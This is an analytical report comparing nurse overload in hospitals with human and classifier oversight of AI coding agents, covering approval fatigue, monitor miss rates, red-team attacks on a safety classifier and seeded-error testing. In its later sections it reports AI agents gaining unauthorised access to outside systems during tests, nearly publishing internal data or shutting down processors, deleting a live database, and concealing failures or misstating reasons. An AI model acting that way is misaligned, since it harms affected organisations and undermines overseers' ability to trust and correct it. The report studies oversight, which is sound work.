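The nurses' accounts come from a small group, including some union representatives, during a contract negotiation, but independent research makes the general pattern more believable. The Markup cites a 2023 academic survey of call centres in four developed countries. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. A survey like this cannot show that AI caused the stress, and it did not measure errors.

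AI at Kaiser has made staff complain more. Nurses signed a petition against the empathy tool, and in March 2026 they held a one-day strike against AI. However, when reporters requested records from California's health-plan regulator in 2024, they found no patient complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls. The calls may have been long enough, but a patient who gets two pieces of advice when the nurse would have given four can't know what was missing, and the nurse never learns what happened after the call.

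Kaiser has gone further in mental health. In *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026), a clinician in one psychiatry department says that the team she works on, which decides how urgently patients need care, shrank from nine to three in just over three years while automated tools took over some of the work. In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers wrote to state and federal regulators. NUHW (2026) alleges that Kaiser has introduced a "fully autonomous" and illegal triage system across Northern California, in which patients fill in a digital questionnaire on their own. Earlier that month, Kaiser had told The Markup that it uses AI with human oversight.

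Both disputes show that automation can provoke complaints, especially when it threatens jobs or increases the pace of work, which is evidence against the simple claim that it silences them. But these complaints are mostly about the technology and how managers use it, so a regulator could ban the empathy tool without learning whether Kaiser has enough nurses.

### Are nurses scarce, or do hospitals choose thin staffing?

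When there aren't enough nurses to hire, software may do work that would otherwise go undone. But if a hospital is choosing to understaff its wards, software may help it employ even fewer nurses.

Sharma (2026), in *America’s health care crisis needs an AI efficiency revolution*, cites an American Hospital Association warning about persistent shortages, rising demand and burnout, and says hospitals should respond by using AI to remove unnecessary work. He argues that adding people to an inefficient process only wastes more people's time.

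Wells and Park call the shortage of nurses a myth, and licensing figures give them some support. Semuels reports that 7 million Americans hold an active licence as a registered or practical nurse, but there were only about 4 million such jobs in 2024. In 2025, 34% more people passed the licensing examination than in 2016. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* counts only registered nurses and reports that 2.3 million of 5.6 million are employed. Semuels' article puts the number of registered-nurse jobs at 3.4 million, so the exact size of the surplus is uncertain. Some licence holders have presumably retired or changed careers for good.

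The most useful evidence concerns why nurses leave. Karen Lasater and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 50,044 hospital nurses in New York and Illinois, Semuels reports. After the pandemic, more than two-thirds said they had too few staff, up from 57% before it. On medical and surgical wards, the average number of patients per nurse rose from 5.7 to 6. About a third of nurses were dissatisfied and intended to leave their employer. Lasater compares the problem to a leaking gas tank because training more nurses achieves little if they leave after a year or two.

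The manager and the union can therefore both be partly right. A hospital may be unable to fill its posts at the pay and workload it offers, even though enough qualified people live nearby. The manager sees this as a shortage, while the union sees it as a choice about pay and workload. Software that made the job more bearable could relieve the shortage itself by bringing some of those people back.

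The dispute also affects how much anyone should trust the warning signals. A hospital that wants more nurses has a strong reason to keep looking for signs of overload after it buys software. A hospital that prefers low staffing has less reason to look, and could present a fall in complaints or recorded vacancies as proof that the shortage is over.

### When software makes overload easier to see

Computers have already made one important warning signal, late patient observations, much easier to count. With paper charts, staff had to go through patients' folders one at a time. Electronic timestamps made the Redfern and Griffiths studies possible. Sena, Dacomi and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracts of the ICARE 2024 78th SIAARTI National Congress*, describe a similar project that used electronic records to look for late and incomplete early warning scores at a large hospital near Milan.

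However, a gap in the record does not always mean missed care. Rossetti gives the example of a patient who is due for insulin before a meal that has not arrived. Giving the insulin on schedule could make the patient's blood sugar fall dangerously low, so a good nurse holds it back, offers crackers and waits for the food. The record shows a late dose. Rossetti then imagines an AI agent tasked with shortening hospital stays. It detects the late dose and urges a junior doctor to follow the protocol, and the doctor gives the insulin. A hospital that automates the search for missed care therefore needs someone who can tell whether a late dose was a lapse or a good decision.

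Breast screening offers a better check on whether automation has reduced people's ability to catch errors. A clinic that uses AI to reduce the number of images radiologists read can count interval cancers, which are those found between screening appointments. This count does not depend on how busy the radiologists feel or what they choose to report. MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading, used interval cancers as its main measure. Wards have no equally clear measure, because patients differ more and staff do many things for each of them.

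### Measuring the signals before and after

The most direct evidence would come from counting missed care, incident reports and complaints on the same wards before and after they adopt AI. Schwabe and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, but they measured time and effort. The CONCERN trial had a control group, but *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* lists its planned outcomes as deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions.

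Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, measured missed care among nurses who use AI. They surveyed 210 intensive-care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals between December 2024 and February 2025, and interviewed 14 nurses. The nurses thought AI tools could help with alerts, workflow and communication, but worried about relying on them too much. Nurses with training or support in using AI did not report significantly more or less missed care than the others.

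Every nurse in the study had already used some kind of AI tool, so there was no comparison group without AI. The researchers collected answers only once and had no logs of how much each nurse used the software or objective measure of workload. They acknowledge that their results do not establish an effect of AI on missed care.

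## What overload looks like when people review the work of AI systems

Hospital studies have measured nurses' time and patients' outcomes more often than the warning signals. Better data come from coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files, because their makers can log every request for approval and every answer. Some have published the results.

### From an agent's action to a person's decision

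An oversight pipeline is the sequence of automated and human checks that an AI system's outputs or actions pass through. Typically, an agent proposes an action, and automated checks allow it, stop it, or send it to a person if the case is doubtful. That person may escalate the hardest cases to someone with more authority.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two versions of this pipeline in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, although it doesn't review every kind. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or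 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Amazon added a similar feature to its coding agent, Kiro, in November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that an AI model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user.

Several measures can show whether reviewers are keeping up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends tracking how long items have been waiting for approval, how long each review takes, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart in a hospital.

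| Signal in the pipeline | What overload tends to do to it | Hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age (how long requests have waited) | Raises it, unless reviewers hurry | Overdue observations, waits for surgery |
| Time per review | Lowers it | Time a nurse spends with each patient |
| Override rate (share of requests that reviewers refuse) | Lowers it as approval becomes a habit | Near-miss reports, which also require someone to notice a problem |
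| Escalation rate | Lowers it if reviewers have no time to look for doubtful cases; raises it if they pass on whatever they can't finish | A ward nurse's calls to a doctor |
| Reviewers' complaints | Raises them while reviewers still try to check everything | Assignment Despite Objection forms |

Software can log everything in the table except the complaints, so overloaded reviewers don't have to find time to file a report. But a low override rate may mean either that the agent rarely does anything wrong or that reviewers have stopped checking its work, and a short review may mean an easy case or a skipped check, as with the handling times in Oliva and Sterman's model.

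Queue figures also don't measure how much reading each request needs. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer has to piece it together. A hundred such cases take more work than a hundred simple ones, just as very ill patients need more nursing than the same number of patients who are nearly ready to go home.

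### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and on a larger scale, than their overseers can keep up with. The term covers both the overload in an oversight pipeline and its effects on reviewers, who come to approve by reflex and may gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that much the same happens to individual users of agents.

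Reid and colleagues write that saturation can go unnoticed and may begin long before any particular failure gets through. Their report is an analytical framework that draws on earlier research, so it does not measure how common this is, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose a reviewer receives 300 requests a day and would need two minutes to check each one properly, or ten hours in total. The reviewer instead spends 20 seconds on each request and finishes in 100 minutes, so no queue forms and the reviewer has little reason to complain. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approved everything would let a harmful action through about once every 33 working days. Every approval before the first harmful one would have been correct, and the reviewer might not hear about the mistake even after it happened.

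Overload is harder to detect in records of AI review than in hospital charts, even before anyone adds an AI checker. A nurse who skips a round of observations leaves a gap in the chart, but when a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, the record still shows a name and time for every decision.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue" and reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, Anthropic reported, the figure was 97%. Giri and Raina report a similar rate for Kiro, which asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions in one week of command-line sessions. Users approved 97.1% of those requests, so out of every 1,000 actions, they were asked to approve about 158 and refused about five.

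A high approval rate can result from careful checking. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 980, or 98%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

The company's other figures give this argument some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they engage with what it proposes. But the two rates would differ even if users read everything with equal care, because a user may reject a plan out of preference for a different design, whereas a request to run a command is mostly a question of safety.

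The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% may also be a sign of overload. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If such rules remove routine requests, a larger proportion of the remaining requests should be doubtful, and careful reviewers would refuse more of them. However, better models could explain the rise, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes deserves more approvals, and the two figures may come from different groups of users.

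People who review one stage of a pipeline carefully can still be careless at another. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The finished code would not show whether an agent had read files outside the project or contacted the network before producing it.

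### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Telling careful approval from habit requires testing reviewers with requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it told them was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

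Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in showing that users could do without the requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything they owned, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Neither point easily explains why their catch rate fell during the session. That decline is the closest these data come to measuring a fall in oversight capacity. The ordinary logs would hardly have shown it, because when one request in 50 is a dangerous command, a catch rate of 17% gives almost the same approval rate as a catch rate of 5%.

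People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 games. Players missed a third of the threats on average. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

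About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, the players knew it was a test, and an average game lasted only about ten decisions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. The two groups differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the research Bainbridge cited on how poorly people watch for rare events. It also suggests a benefit of automated filters. Filtering out harmless requests makes dangerous ones a larger share of what remains, so people may pay closer attention, unless they assume the filter has already dealt with anything serious.

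The classifier's 89% also depends on the kind of danger. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of deliberately ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions. The article cites the older 93% approval figure, so the test may have used an earlier version. Ambiguous cases are also harder than the obvious dangers in Anthropic's study, and they are where review by a person with time to think matters most.

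### Time spent reviewing code

Approving an agent's actions is the first round of checking, and code review is usually the second. When the agent has finished, a developer submits the new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, those who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. It presents this as higher output and gives no figures for how long colleagues spend reviewing each one.

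That missing figure matters because reviewers have limited time. If a team sets aside 20 hours a week for reviews and receives 40 pull requests, each gets 30 minutes. With 50 pull requests, each gets 24 minutes. The team still clears its queue every week and its output figure rises by a quarter, but each change gets a fifth less review time. This would do no harm if AI-written code needed less checking or if reviewers had good tools. To find out, a company would have to record both review time and the number of errors found later.

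### A failure-to-rescue rate for AI

The hospital measure can be adapted to an oversight pipeline. A harmful action takes the place of a complication, and a harmful action that no check stops takes the place of a death:

failure-to-rescue rate for AI = harmful actions that get through ÷ all harmful actions that agents attempt

In Anthropic's study, the rate was 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier, counting each planted command as a harmful action.

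An invented example shows how this rate can rise while the usual signals improve. A company's agents attempt 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. People review every action and catch 80% of the harmful ones, so they stop 16 and let four through.

The company then expands to 5,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its reviewers can still check only 1,000, so it installs an AI filter to choose which ones they see. The filter sends them 90 of the harmful actions and lets the other 10 go ahead. The reviewers again catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, or 72, and miss 18. Including the 10 they never saw, 28 harmful actions get through.

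| | People review everything | AI filter chooses what people review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful actions | 20 | 100 |
| Actions that people review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions that people catch | 16 | 72 |
| Override rate | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Harmful actions that get through | 4 | 28 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 20% | 28% |

The human reviewers' queue is the same size as before. They catch four and a half times as many harmful actions, and their override rate has risen, which looks like greater vigilance. A manager could reasonably report this as a success. But nobody counts the harmful actions that get through, which have risen sevenfold.

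Without the filter, reviewers who picked 1,000 of the 5,000 actions at random would see about 20 harmful ones and catch 16, leaving 84 to get through. The filter prevents most of that harm, but the company would be wrong to conclude that its pipeline was as reliable as before the expansion.

The daily number of catches could also stay high while the reviewers got much worse. If they grew tired and caught only 60% of the harmful actions in their queue, they would still stop 54 a day, more than three times the original number, while 46 got through. Their catch rate could fall to 18% before the count dropped back to 16.

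### When AI makes overload loud and when it makes it quiet

AI tends to make overload visible when it gives people more work to check. The first coding agents did this by repeatedly asking for approval. Kiro's users complained publicly, and Giri and Raina quote one who was "really tired of approving every single request". Those complaints were a useful warning that the tool required more decisions than its users could make properly.

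Some users dealt with the problem by turning the requests off. In the week that Giri and Raina studied, 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with a setting that let the agent use its tools without asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a similar mode. These sessions have no queue and give the user nothing to complain about, but only because nobody is checking. This is a clear case of masking, and people caused it themselves, before any AI took over the checking.

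Auto mode also removes the requests, but it replaces them with another check, a classifier. Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic's evidence suggests that much of this drop in interruptions is relief from overload, since the classifier caught far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

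That second comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions.

Auto mode has also created a new warning signal, because the classifier logs every action it blocks. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one block. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to publish an internal report on a public website after an upload failed, and another that was about to shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. These are like near misses on a hospital ward, except that nobody has to write a report to record them. However, the log contains only the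 dangers the classifier detected, so a fall in blocks could mean that agents are behaving better or that the classifier is missing more.

An automated check can also stop working properly without producing any signal. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An overworked human team would probably have complained, slowed down or lost staff in that time.

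### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

A company that runs an oversight pipeline usually decides what the public learns about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, covering both automated checks after the event and measures that block actions beforehand. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low, up from very low in the previous report.

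METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version of this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

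The distinction between limited capabilities and good safeguards resembles Silber's distinction between complications and rescue. If risk is low because of what models cannot yet do, it could grow as they improve, even if the monitoring stays the same, just as deaths would rise at a hospital that responds slowly if its patients became sicker.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of the monitoring as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because the examples remain unpublished, outsiders know that the reviewers came to view the monitoring less favourably but cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

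METR faced tighter limits in a later assessment on a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on removed material. Disclosing the removals is better than leaving material out silently, as reportedly happened with the total average wait in the Social Security audit, but readers still have to take more of the conclusions on trust.

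### Where the hospital comparison fails

A hospital knows roughly how many of its patients have serious complications, because most severe ones eventually become obvious. A company knows only about the harmful actions attempted by its agents that a check caught or that caused visible damage. The rest are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the failure-to-rescue rate, so the measured rate is lower than the true one.

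In the example with 100 harmful actions, suppose only three of the 28 that got through were ever discovered. The company would know of 75 harmful actions, the 72 its reviewers caught and those three, and would calculate a failure-to-rescue rate of 4% when the true rate is 28%. Silber's rule of counting every death as a complication solves a similar problem in hospitals, but only because hospitals can count deaths.

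Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how uncertain a count of them can be. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

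Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is fairly reassuring about incidents of that kind. But nobody knows how many incidents of a different kind it would have missed, and the fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

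Public records don't fill the gap. Reid and colleagues point out that the main databases of AI incidents record harm only after it becomes public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose it. Records of failures that someone contained in time, the equivalent of near misses, are especially scarce.

Agents can also leave less time for a rescue. When a patient starts to bleed after an operation, there may be hours for a nurse to notice and a doctor to act. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. If an action can't be undone, people have to catch it before it happens.

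European law has not fully dealt with this difference, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The paper argues that the rules assume people can understand an agent's actions in real time and can stop or reverse them. The Act also does little to make the organisations that use these systems carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. An organisation could therefore assign competent people to oversight, as the Act requires, and still give them far more to check than they have time for. These duties will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

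The other major difference is that the checker and the system it checks may make the same mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same actions. A doctor and a nurse may miss some of the same things, but they have different training and usually see the patient at different times.

Reid and colleagues warn that AI models used as judges can make errors that correlate with those of the systems they judge. The risk seems greatest when both come from the same developer. For example, Claude reviewed the transcripts of its own tests, and Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Those reviews may be right, but they provide less independent confirmation than reviews by a person or an unrelated model would.

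Even a person and an AI checker can miss some of the same problems. Anthropic's figures for its 1,053 testers let readers calculate how often each check caught what the other missed.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, but they caught six. Using the testers and the classifier together would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous, and rested reviewers who saw only doubtful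 cases might have caught many more of those the classifier missed.

Outside testers can find some of these shared weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried artificial attacks on the classifier and reported the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

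## Ways to keep overload visible

An institution that hands work to software needs at least one measure that still reveals overload when the automation absorbs the work and the staff say nothing. Counts of overdue observations stop doing so once sensors take the readings, and workload complaints depend on somebody complaining. The time a nurse takes to reach the bedside after an abnormal reading remains useful, because neither punctual sensors nor silent staff can shorten it. Few routine management figures are as good, so institutions mostly have to create such measures deliberately.

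### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known fault that someone places in the work to measure how often checkers catch it. Airports do this in X-ray screening, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener the threat was artificial, whether they caught it or missed it. Because the airport knows how many images it inserted, it can calculate a catch rate without relying on screeners to report how tired they are.

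Reid and colleagues, in their report for the Gradient Institute, recommend that companies test AI approval queues by planting synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of past near misses. For a replay, someone first has to work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the company then compares it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with planted commands and found that testers caught fewer of them as a session went on.

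A company that plants errors to test its review process needs to plant some before the AI filter, to measure how many the whole pipeline catches, and some after it, to measure how many the reviewers catch. A good filter can keep the overall catch rate high even when the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

The main limit is statistical. If checkers catch a share *p* of *n* seeds, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

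margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 seeds a month and a true catch rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. A month of seeding will usually reveal a fall in a team's catch rate from 90% to 70%, but not one from 75% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that five-point fall, the company would need about 1,250 seeds before it and another 1,250 after, which would take more than four years at 50 a month. Comparing one full year with the next would reveal it only about half the time. Seeding is therefore a good way to detect a collapse, but it is poor at detecting the slow erosion that Oliva and Sterman described at the bank. It also provides almost no information about individuals, since 50 seeds shared among ten reviewers leave five each.

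Checkers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Suppose they recognise a share *r* of them as fakes and catch the rest at their true rate, *c*:

measured catch rate = r + (1 − r) × c

Suppose reviewers at first recognise none of the errors planted to test them, and catch 70% of planted and real errors alike. A year later, they recognise 40% of the planted errors on sight but catch only half of the real ones. If they also catch half of the planted errors they don't recognise, the measured rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is still 70%, so the test masks the decline it was meant to expose. Fresh planted errors help, and so do replays of real cases, which look less artificial. An unhurried second check of a random sample of real work would expose the decline, because the sample contains no planted errors to recognise.

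Seeded tests change reviewers' work as well as measuring it. If real dangers are rare, nearly every dangerous request a reviewer sees will be a test. This may keep reviewers alert, in which case the measured detection rate will be higher than the true rate for a team without seeded tests. It may also teach them that dangerous requests are never real, so they need to treat every one as genuine until the system tells them otherwise.

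Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have reason to aim at it. Reviewers whose pay depends on how they handle seeds will learn to do well on them. Reporting the rate only for the whole team would reduce this pressure, and little information would be lost because each person sees so few seeds.

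Hospitals can't use the method as freely. A planted command on a computer can be set up to do nothing if the reviewer approves it, but a planted mistake on a drug chart could reach a patient. A ward could send a test alert and time the response, but that would pull a nurse away from someone who is ill. Timing the response to real alerts is usually better.

### Looking for harm in the records

Hospitals can also search for harm directly by reviewing patients' records with the Global Trigger Tool, a method from the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement. Two reviewers, usually nurses, each read a random sample of discharged patients' records, often about 20 a month, and spend no more than 20 minutes on each. They look for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an unplanned return to surgery or a dose of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid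 overdose. When they find one, they check whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor confirms the result.

In a 2011 comparison at American hospitals, Classen and colleagues found that the tool detected many times as much harm as voluntary reporting. The American inspectors reached a similar finding. The tool doesn't depend on the staff on duty to report anything, so it avoids the ambiguity that makes counts of incident reports so hard to interpret.

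The tool only partly passes the test, because many triggers are recorded only if somebody acts. A patient gets naloxone when a nurse notices that he has almost stopped breathing. If no one notices, that trigger never enters the record, and the harm appears later as a cardiac arrest or a death. An overloaded ward could therefore produce fewer mild triggers and more severe ones, and a reviewer who counted only the total might miss the change.

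Twenty records a month also give a very rough estimate of the harm rate. If care harms a quarter of patients, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with five or six for a whole year's records. Reading the records takes the two reviewers about 13 hours a month in total. The tool counts harm from every cause, so to detect overload, a hospital has to match each event with the ward's staffing at the time.

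### A telephone line for worried families

Relatives often sit with a patient for hours, and they can still notice a change when software has taken over a nurse's readings. In England, Martha's Rule now lets patients, families and staff call at any hour for a rapid review by a critical care outreach team from outside the ward. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care sooner, and NIHR Central London PSRC, a patient-safety research group, says her family's concerns had gone unheeded. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule* (2026), the standard contract requires every NHS trust to have every part of the rule in place by 31 March 2027.

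People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The fullest breakdown, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), covers the first 13,481 calls.

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
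| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer of care (for example, to intensive care or a specialist) and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. In the remaining 42%, the reviewing team gave advice but did not change anything.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of those cases the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of these low-score calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. When staff took a score at the time of the review, it was still too low in 77% of cases. Taking scores more punctually would probably not have triggered a review for most of these patients, so a ward that automates its observations still needs a way for people to call for one.

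The comparison makes the scores look worse than they are. Patients with high scores should already be getting a review, so calls disproportionately concern patients with low scores. Nobody knows how many of these patients would have had the same treatment a few hours later without a call. NHS England advises caution about these figures, and Healthcare Today reports that a three-year national research programme began in July.

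The number of calls is a weak gauge of overload. It rose from 1.7 per reporting hospital site in September 2024 to 5.5 in March 2026, but the scheme was spreading and more people were hearing about it. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing its figures with earlier reports. A site that averages 5.5 calls a month would also get between two and ten calls in most months by chance alone.

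What callers say is more informative. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar line for six years. For many years the line took five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a relative's condition. Now that more people know about the scheme, it also gets calls about complaints and waiting times, and the nurse wants the NHS to provide other routes for them. That request is reasonable because the nurse's job is to reach patients in danger, but a call about a long wait may be just what a manager needs to detect overload. Among the calls that were not about deterioration, NHS England counted 392 about delayed investigations and 494 about problems or delays with medicines. It began recording those two categories only in June 2025. Hospitals could send such calls to someone other than the outreach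 team and still count them.

It is hard to judge how much staff time the scheme takes. Healthcare Today reports that a pilot in the emergency departments of seven trusts needed no additional clinical staff, but the pilot drew only 69 calls in about half a year, or one or two per trust each month. The scheme also depends on someone who notices a problem, knows the number and feels able to ring, and a confused patient without visitors has no such person. Healthcare Management's *Over 12,000 calls to Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that Wes Streeting, as health secretary, acknowledged there was more to do before everyone who needed the scheme could use it.

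### Software that reports its own effort

Norman thought automation should show people how hard it is working. On a ward, a line on the manager's chart could show how many hours of nursing work the software does each day. If sensors take 120 sets of readings a day and a nurse used to need five minutes for each, that figure is ten hours. With it beside the rota, a manager can compare the hours saved with the hours cut, which a chart of overdue observations doesn't allow. If the hospital has since cut the rota by 12 nursing hours a day, the ward has two hours less than before for everything else.

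The figure keeps updating even when staff report no problems, and it rises as the software does more. It takes almost no work to produce once someone has written the code. But it measures only effort, and a manager also needs a limit to compare that effort with, which the ward doesn't know.

Reviewers' effort also leaves traces. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise when an agent's work becomes more complicated. The second sign is more useful because it still works when reviewers get faster overall. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on both a one-line change and a change to a payment system, experience is an unlikely explanation. Mitchell and colleagues also propose, as their own idea, tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

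An AI agent's written account of its own work is a poor substitute for such logs. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or misstated the reasons for their actions, and recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw records.

### The Gradient Institute's controls in one review team

Reid and colleagues combine several controls to deal with oversight saturation, the point at which agents act faster than people can check them. The most important is a limit on how much each reviewer may have to check in a given time. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

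For example, a team of five reviewers might each have six hours a day, or 30 hours in total, to check 1,500 requests from agents. A proper check takes two minutes. Without a ceiling on daily reviews, the team spends 72 seconds on each request, clears the queue by evening and looks efficient. With a ceiling of 900, the most the team can check properly in 30 hours, 600 requests are left after the first day and 3,000 after five days. The ceiling replaces a hidden loss of quality with a delay that people will complain about, though it adds no capacity.

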